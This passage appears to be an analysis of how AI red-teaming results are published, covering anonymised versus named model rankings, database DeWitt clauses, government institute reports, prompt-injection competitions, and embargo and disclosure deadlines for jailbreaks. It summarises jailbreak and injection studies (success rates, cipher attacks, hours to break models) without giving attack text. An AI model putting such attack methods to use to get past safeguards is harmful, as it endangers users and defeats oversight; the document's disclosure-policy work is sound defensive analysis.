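The names also let readers compare developers and track a fix. Alder's developer cut the attack's success rate from 48% to 15% in three months, and its current model resists the attack better than its competitor's. Readers of the anonymised column can't tell that Models A and B come from the same company, so they can't see this improvement. A hospital choosing between the two June models couldn't tell from the labels which product is more resistant, and one still running Alder 2 wouldn't know to upgrade.

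The anonymised column still shows that the attack works on all three models and that its success rate varies widely, which may be enough for a paper about the attack itself. Pooling the results gives readers even less information, because the average of 31% hides the variation. If the researchers wrote only "Alder", a customer would see two very different results and not know which applied to her version.

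### The DeWitt clause in databases

Database companies have restricted the publication of test results since the 1980s. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, developed a set of speed tests with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill and published results for several named databases. Oracle's database did badly. In one test, which involved selecting records from a table without an index, it scored 194 while the others scored between 15 and 53 (lower is better), according to figures reproduced in Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking their database*.

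DeWitt told Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, reacted by phoning DeWitt's department head and saying, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept DeWitt. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent, and other vendors copied the term, which became known as the DeWitt clause. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) reports that Microsoft and Sybase had the clause by 2003.

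The clause bans publishing results, but some users publish them without naming the product. Luu describes people who write online that their managers moved them from Postgres, a free database, to "some commercial database" that was much slower. Readers can't tell whether it was Oracle's, Microsoft's or someone else's, so the complaint puts no pressure on the company responsible.

There is little firm evidence about how much the DeWitt clause suppressed. Dyck, who tested databases for the trade magazine eWeek, wrote that vendors' threats had stifled free speech and blocked improvements that public tests would have prompted. Ozar, in *The DeWitt Clause*, says the clause is why people rarely see database benchmarks. Both know the industry well, but neither Dyck nor Luu counts the tests that went unpublished.

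Companies sometimes used such terms against reviewers. After a magazine published an unfavourable review of Network Associates' firewall software in 1999, the company accused the magazine of breaking a licence term that required written permission for reviews and tests, according to the legal news site Out-Law. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2002 and won in January 2003.

That ruling does not settle whether DeWitt clauses are enforceable, because it came from a trial court and accounts of its reasoning differ. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce DOCKET SHEET* (2003) reports that the court held the restriction unenforceable because it appeared in a notice separate from the licence agreement. *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, says the court did not explain why. The court also found the notice deceptive, because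 customers might think a law outside the contract banned unauthorised reviews. An assessor who signs an NDA with an AI developer could not easily rely on either ground, since the restriction is in the contract and she knows where it comes from.

FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) reports that vendors defended the clause by arguing that reviewers who had to ask for consent would get the latest software and documentation, and so write more accurate reviews. Wheeler, in *The DeWitt clause’s censorship should be illegal*, answers that the remedy for a misleading test is to let other people repeat it and publish their own results.

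IBM's terms, as Luu quotes them, protect accuracy without giving IBM a veto. Customers may publish benchmarks if they disclose their complete method, install the latest updates and follow IBM's advice on tuning. Luu adds that people could take this openness as a sign that IBM's database is faster than its rivals', though he would prefer actual figures.

Within about forty years of DeWitt's paper, competition had led some vendors to drop the clause. Databricks (2021), a data software company, removed it from its terms and called on the rest of the industry to follow. Its competitor Snowflake made a similar change, according to Cube, and SingleStore announced another in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*. But many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*.

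### How government institutes handle names

The UK's AISI (2024) anonymised the five language models in its first technical results, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and gave no reason for doing so. The public already used all five. AISI attacked the safeguards of every model except Yellow. Under simple attacks, each of the four gave a harmful answer to almost every question at least once in five attempts. Green answered up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any attack.

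The institute sent each developer detailed findings about its own model, so the companies knew which model was Green but their customers did not. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was also unknown whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

AISI did explain why it didn't label models or developers in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 30 systems. It wanted to show broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers. This works well for a chart of how quickly AI systems are improving at biology or hacking, since the trend doesn't depend on who built each system.

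Withholding model names works less well for results about safeguards. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. An expert broke "Model A" in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break "Model B", which came out six months later. The institute presents this as evidence that some safeguards are improving. But it does not reveal whether the two models come from the same developer, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or two companies differed all along.

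The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributed the difference mainly to how much effort companies had put into their defences and which systems they chose to protect. Customers and regulators would want to know which companies those were. Without names, developers that spent heavily on safeguards get no credit, and those that didn't avoid public criticism.

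AISI names models when it reports on one at a time and withholds names mainly when it compares several. In 2026, for example, it published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it described as the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR named the four companies but let them anonymise particular facts. When a report attributes a monitoring failure to one unnamed company out of four, the other three also fall under suspicion and can't clear themselves without revealing something about their own systems.

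### Public competitions name the models they rank

Two large competitions hid the models' names from the attackers and later published the names. The first ran for a month in 2025, and almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the attacks' success rates by model name. The sponsors included the UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several of the 22 models were unreleased at the time.

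*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. The 464 participants hid instructions in material such as emails and code files to try to make an agent do something harmful without telling its user. The organisers gave each participant a different set of random labels for the 13 models, so that people wouldn't choose targets by reputation. In the published ranking, attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

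Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors, so developers will sometimes co-author a ranking of their own products. But nobody from Google, whose model came last, is a co-author, so the paper doesn't show how a collaborating company would have reacted to coming last.

The organisers named the models and protected users by withholding most of the attacks. They published the test environments and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The organisers thus distinguished between results and methods, as advocates of free publication do.

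### The case for anonymity

Anonymity may persuade companies to take part. Even a government institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, which gives it a reason not to publish a ranking of named models. Anthropic's refusal in September 2026 was the first time it had left the UK AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, though nothing links that refusal to the naming of models in published results.

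This argument is much stronger for unreleased models than for public ones. Anyone with an account could have tested the five models in the institute's 2024 post, so the institute didn't need to keep them anonymous to get access. It may still have wanted to stay on good terms with companies whose next models it hoped to test early.

Anonymity can also avoid directing attackers to the weakest model. If a report names a product that is vulnerable to a jailbreak already circulating online, more people will try the jailbreak on it. But an attacker can find the weakest of five public models by trying the same jailbreak on each, perhaps in an afternoon. A hospital or a school is much less likely to run that test, so over time anonymity probably withholds more information from customers than from attackers. Anonymity helps most when the attack is hard to find and the developer is about to fix the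 flaw.

Finally, when a paper names the models, readers may overlook the method and read too much into the ranking. The Canadian institute's guidance, published by ISED, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 questions out of 100 correctly, a difference that may be due to chance. Differences in how researchers tested each model can also mislead readers. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and the organisers warned that this may have inflated its attack success rate. In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in all but three of the models, so most of the rates may not apply to customers who leave it on.

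A report can deal with these problems by printing the margins of error and the settings beside the names, as the Canadian institute recommends. Comparability is also an aim of the first joint guidance from the international network of government institutes, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Researchers can't compare two institutes' results on a model if one of them replaces its name with a code name such as Purple.

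### Delayed naming

A researcher can compromise by publishing a result under a label and naming the model later. If the model is unreleased, the delay does readers little harm, because they can't yet buy it or repeat the test. Customers can start choosing the model once it is released, so the researcher should name it by the release date, or by a fixed final date if the developer hasn't released it by then.

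The later announcement also has to identify the exact version. The UK AISI notes that it sometimes tests models with safeguards that differ from those in the public version. If it announced only that "Model A" was Birch 5, customers might wrongly apply the result to a version with stronger or weaker filters.

Delayed naming is harder when one report covers several companies. If a report compares unreleased models from three known developers, readers can work out who made the third model once the other two launch and are named. The assessor could warn the companies about this beforehand, or publish a separate report on each model.

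The model clause for limited review lets an assessor disclose which models she tested. A developer worried about revealing an unannounced product could reasonably ask for one exception: "The assessor will refer to an unreleased model by a label until its release or six months after the test, whichever comes first. She may then publish its name, its version and any differences from the released product."

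## Whether embargoes protect users or the developer's reputation

An embargo gives the developer time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it, which protects users. It also lets the developer launch the model and sign up customers before those customers hear that the model's safeguards failed. Both can happen in the same few weeks, so whether an embargo protects users depends on how long it lasts and what it covers.

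### When delay reduces harm

An embargo reduces harm if the developer fixes the flaw before the embargo ends and few attackers find it independently in the meantime.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher publishes a working jailbreak immediately, and people try to misuse it 100 times a day. If the developer needs 30 days to fix it, there are 3,000 attempts before the fix. Under an embargo, only people who find the jailbreak independently can use it. If they make 5 attempts a day, there are 150 attempts over the same 30 days.

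Without a deadline, the developer may put other work ahead of the repair. If the fix then takes 300 days, the total rises to 1,500 attempts. That is half the 3,000 expected if the method is published at once, but ten times as many as under the 30-day embargo.

If the developer never fixes the flaw, the embargo only postpones the harm. A 90-day embargo would limit misuse to 450 attempts during that period, but misuse would then rise to 100 attempts a day. Permanently withholding the method would prevent most of those later attempts, but the researcher could do that and still tell people the flaw exists.

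| Case | Attempts a day | Days until the fix | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method published at once | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Embargo, quick fix | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Embargo with no deadline, slow fix | 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Embargo, many independent finders, quick fix | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 90-day embargo, no fix | 5, then 100 | Never | 450 by day 90, then 100 more each day |

An embargo does less harm than immediate publication if the number of attempts per day during the embargo, multiplied by the days until the fix, is less than 3,000. The developer would therefore have just under 600 days to fix the problem at 5 attempts a day, and just under 60 days at 50 a day.

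The calculation treats all misuse as equally harmful, although one attempt to make a weapon matters more than a thousand pranks. It also leaves out people who would have chosen differently had they known about the flaw, such as a school that buys the model on day 200 of a 300-day embargo.

### What deadlines have done in software security

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the responsible company (the vendor) 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If not, the team publishes at the deadline, though it may allow 14 more days when a fix is about to arrive. The vendor has only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

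For more than a decade before Project Zero, its researchers let vendors decide when flaws would be disclosed. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the team's deadline policy, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time by July 2025. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the team introduced a 14-day extension, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The cluster of fixes just after day 90 suggests that many vendors time their fixes to the deadline.

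These are Google Project Zero's own figures, and they have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

A deadline can be worthwhile even if developers sometimes miss it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 flaws like the one above. Without a deadline, each takes 300 days to fix, and the total is 150,000 attempts. With a 90-day deadline, the developer fixes 95 of them in 60 days, at 300 attempts each, and the other five 30 days after publication, at 3,450 attempts each. The total is 45,750, less than a third of what it was without a deadline. But the five missed deadlines account for more than a third of those attempts, so a deadline works badly if developers often miss it.

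In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of making it (Willis, 2025). The announcement names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but the team holds back all technical details until the deadline. The policy is mainly meant to alert companies that build on the flawed product, which often take a long time to pass a fix on to their users.

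In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomed the pressure the change put on vendors but worried that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He added that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products. A finder can therefore have a reputational motive to publish, just as a developer can have one to delay.

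Google Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, partly addresses this concern. By 3 November 2026, it listed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median time to closure of 42 days. Three had taken more than 90 days. Another six were still open past their deadline, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products. The team applies the same rule to every vendor and publishes the dates, so outsiders can see that Google also misses deadlines.

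Other research on whether disclosure speeds up repairs is older and less clear. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) concluded in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that it does. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed their data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to fix than privately reported ones, perhaps because finders reported the most severe flaws privately and vendors fixed those first.

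After adjusting for severity and other factors, Shape of Code estimated that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to fix on average, but only about 13% longer when the flaws were severe. The post's statistical output doesn't clearly support these figures, because the positive value for private reporting would normally mean faster fixes in this type of model. The model also fits the data poorly, so the reanalysis is weak evidence for either side.

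Some evidence also counts against early publication. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. They found that releasing attack code before a patch gives criminals a head start and does not make companies hurry. Because they studied only exploited flaws, they can't show how often early publication did no harm. Their finding also concerns working attack code, which a researcher can withhold when announcing a flaw.

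Embargoes protect users less when other people find the same flaws, and AI tools are making that more common. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed to a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but within hours other people had independently found and published the same kind of flaw, before any of the distributors had a patch ready.

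Some maintainers of open-source software now doubt that embargoes are worth the effort. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described a flood of reports overwhelming projects that already limited embargoes to 90 days. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes another participant who went further and said people should treat such flaws as already public. These are anecdotes from people with heavy workloads, but they are consistent with Anthropic's decision to cut its deadline for serious flaws in other companies' software to 30 days.

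### How far the software evidence applies to language models

Jailbreaks are hard to fix completely because a new filter may block one phrasing but leave the underlying weakness. Under its draft severity scale, Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's rating if the attack exploits a fundamental capability and a fix will take a long time. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguised the text with some kind of cipher. Blocking one of those 19 may do little to stop the others.

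An embargo that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" may never end, or may end whenever the developer decides that a partial fix is good enough. The developer and the researchers could agree on a measurable threshold. For example, they could treat a jailbreak as fixed once it works in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts on an agreed set of questions, including reworded versions of the attack. The embargo would still need an end date in case the developer never reached the threshold.

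When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero stops treating the report as a security matter and publishes the details. OpenAI may be right that jailbreaks are not bugs it can fix directly, but a company that can't promise a fix has a weak case for asking researchers to stay silent until there is one. Applying Project Zero's rule in full to jailbreaks would be risky because it would release methods that still work. A researcher could instead publish the result and withhold the method.

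The risks differ because a jailbreak is easier to use than most software flaws. Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, since each is usually only one part of a working attack and the rest takes skill to build. A universal jailbreak may need no further work, since anyone can paste it into a chat window. The 100 attempts a day in the example are therefore more plausible for a published jailbreak than for a typical software flaw.

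The developer of a closed-weight model can give every user a new filter at once, so users don't need 30 days to install it, as they might with ordinary software. Outsiders also can't inspect the filter to work out what it blocks, the way attackers do with software patches. A fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so an embargo on a jailbreak mostly postpones the harm, unless it gives companies that run the model time to add their own filters.

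Nobody has published how often attackers independently find the same jailbreak, but the effort a jailbreak took gives some indication of how easily others could find it. The UK AISI broke "Model A" in 10 minutes, and an embargo on that jailbreak would protect few people because many attackers could do the same. There is a better reason to delay publishing the attack on "Model B", which took seven hours and which fewer attackers could probably repeat on their own.

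When an attack works on several developers' models, it is unclear whose fix should end the embargo. Suppose one developer fixes the flaw in 20 days, another in 60, and a third never does. If the researcher waits for all three, the third can keep the finding secret indefinitely. If she publishes the method after 20 days, she exposes the other two developers' users. A common deadline of, say, 90 days would prevent indefinite secrecy and leave only the third developer's users exposed.

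There is some reason to limit how many people know about a flaw. Google Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with companies that a flaw merely affects, because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower fixes. But another developer with the same weakness has to repair its own model, and it can't start until someone tells it. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that how long a software vendor takes to fix a flaw depends partly on which other vendors have the same flaw, including those in different markets.

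Project Zero's 2025 change would be the easiest to adapt to AI. A researcher could announce that she had reported a universal jailbreak, giving the model's name, the date of her report and the date she planned to publish more. Attackers would learn little from this, because the UK AISI has already said it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Customers would find out that somebody had broken this particular model and could ask the developer about its progress on a fix.

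### Disclosure timelines in 2025 and 2026

AI researchers adopted the 90-day convention early. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors gave OpenAI 90 days before they published an attack that made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. But *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that vendors' disclosure policies lagged behind both academic research and actual incidents in addressing AI flaws.

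The clearest recent example of companies using the delay to make repairs involves a privacy flaw. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that someone watching encrypted traffic could often tell what topic a user was discussing with a model. They notified the providers of the 28 models they had tested. Four providers introduced countermeasures before publication, while others declined or didn't reply. Each of the three defences the researchers tested reduces the risk, but none removes it.

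The UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which describes a new class of attack on deployed safeguards, while the affected companies were still working on defences. At least six weeks before publication, the researchers disclosed the attack to the two companies whose systems they had tested. They did not publish the code, the attack text or important details of the method.

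Other researchers made different choices about what to release. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) provides attack templates so that others can reproduce the work, although disclosure was still under way when the researchers submitted the paper. *ADVERSA* (2026) withheld its exact prompts, but its author did not notify any company because the general techniques were already widely known. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), which covers systems that let AI agents make purchases, embargoed operational details for a fixed 90 days and published the rest immediately.

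Researchers may also struggle to get a reply. For *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers emailed Anthropic's user-safety address twice, received "no meaningful feedback" and eventually wrote to individual employees whose addresses they found on research papers. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the findings on.

| Work | When developers heard | When the work appeared | What developers had done by then |
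|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Bar Or | June 2025 | November 2025 | Four had added countermeasures |
| *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* | At least six weeks before publication | February 2026 | Both had reproduced the attack and were working on defences |
| *ADVERSA* | No notice | March 2026 | Does not apply |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | 21 January 2026 | June 2026 | No completed fix reported |
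| *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* | 6 July 2026 | July 2026, with full details due on 4 October | Google's reward programme had declined the reports; two other responses were pending |
| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* | April and May 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI had passed the report on; no fix reported |

None of these accounts reports a complete repair before publication, even after five months. That supports the view that an embargo on a jailbreak needs an end date that doesn't depend on a fix. But six examples are too few to establish how long repairs usually take, and the accounts come from the researchers, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed to the researchers. Developers can also move faster under pressure. Anthropic had a new classifier for the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5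 within three weeks of launching the model, at a time when it could not sell access to the model.

All of these researchers could also publish without a developer's consent. A sample of published papers can't show how long embargoes last when the developer decides when they end.

### Six tests of what an embargo is for

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can compare an embargo with what protecting users would require. Six features help to separate the two motives:

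- **A fixed end date.** A developer that needs time for a repair can say how much. If it can extend the embargo at will, it can wait until the finding no longer matters to customers.
- **An earlier end if the fix arrives.** Once a repair works, there is much less reason to keep the flaw secret.
- **A scope limited to operational detail.** Attackers need the method. A success rate mostly helps customers and embarrasses the company.
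- **Freedom to warn other affected developers.** Their users face the same danger, and a confidential warning need not make the finding public.
- **Equal treatment of favourable results.** If "nobody broke the model" may appear today, "somebody broke the model" should not have to wait six months.
- **Freedom to say that a finding exists.** Such a statement can leave out the method and still let customers ask questions.

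Embargoes should treat favorable and unfavorable results equally, but this test doesn't apply to attack methods. It is reasonable to delay only the details of successful attacks, because failed ones give the developer nothing to repair. The need for time to make repairs doesn't justify publishing a low attack success rate at launch and withholding a high one.

### Three published terms

The tests can be applied to the confidentiality rules of Anthropic's biology bounty, Anthropic's disclosure policy for ordinary security flaws, and the publication clause in OpenAI's assessor contract excerpts.

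| Test | Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic's security policy | OpenAI's publication clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date? | No | No | No |
| Ends with the fix? | No, the bar covers resolved jailbreaks | Only if Anthropic gives written notice | No |
| Limited to operational detail? | No | No | No |
| May the researcher warn other developers? | Only with consent | Yes, about similar flaws in their services | Only with approval |
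| Same rule for favourable results? | Yes on paper | Does not apply, since it covers only flaws | Yes on paper |
| May she say a finding exists? | Only with consent | Only after written notice | Only with approval |

As written, the bounty and the OpenAI clause pass the test of equal treatment because they require permission for everything. Whether they pass in practice depends on which requests each company approves, and neither company publishes figures on this.

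Anthropic's best defence for banning disclosure of resolved jailbreaks is that someone could still adapt the technique or use it on another company's model. That may justify withholding the method for years, but not withholding the fact that a jailbreak existed.

Two other facts make such a broad bar harder to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic says one aim of the bounty is to encourage people to report jailbreaks that are already public, and secrecy about those protects few users. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* drew some of its 28 attacks from bounty submissions and catalogued all 28 in an appendix. If researchers can safely publish that much about bounty submissions, it should also be safe for participants to publish much less.

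Anthropic's security policy is easier to defend. An ordinary security flaw may expose customers' data, and even a vague announcement could direct attackers to the right part of the system. Anthropic also asks researchers to include any publication plans in their reports, and promises its best efforts to complete its investigation promptly. Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies, which Anthropic would have little reason to encourage if the policy were designed purely to protect its reputation.

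The policy's weakness is that it sets no deadline. A policy can set a normal deadline and allow exceptions, which would address any objection Anthropic could raise that no single period suits every flaw. Project Zero had extended its deadlines for only 10 of 2,103 flaws, including one extension to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. A 90-day limit with similar exceptions would give researchers a date without forcing Anthropic to rush a difficult repair.

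OpenAI's best defence is that an unreleased model has no public users, so delaying publication until launch does outsiders little harm and protects the company's plans. This defence fails if the same attack works on models that people already use, because the developers of those models need a warning straight away. It also stops applying on launch day, when customers start to need the information, but the approval requirement continues after launch.

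OpenAI could justify keeping its right of approval after launch by citing the need to protect trade secrets and check facts. Neither reason depends much on how long a repair takes. The exceptions clause does set a time limit for most information, but the limit is two years, more than eight times Project Zero's 90 days.

Failing these tests doesn't prove that a company wants to hide bad news. Its lawyers may have reused a standard NDA without considering jailbreaks. A single clause can also protect both users and the company's reputation. If a developer keeps a jailbreak secret for 30 days and then announces the attack and the repair together, users avoid a month of misuse and the company gets much better press coverage. This is acceptable if the 30 days were long enough to be useful and the company could not extend the embargo far beyond them.

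A developer's concern for its reputation can help users. Disclosure deadlines probably work because vendors don't want unfixed flaws published, and a company that can postpone publication indefinitely loses that incentive to fix them.

The model clause for limited review meets most of these tests. Its longest delay is 30 working days, or six weeks, which is also the minimum notice the UK AISI gave for its February 2026 attack. But the clause doesn't specify whether an assessor may warn other developers during that time. Adding one sentence would settle the question: "The assessor may at any time give another developer, in confidence, the details it needs to find and repair the same flaw in its own models."
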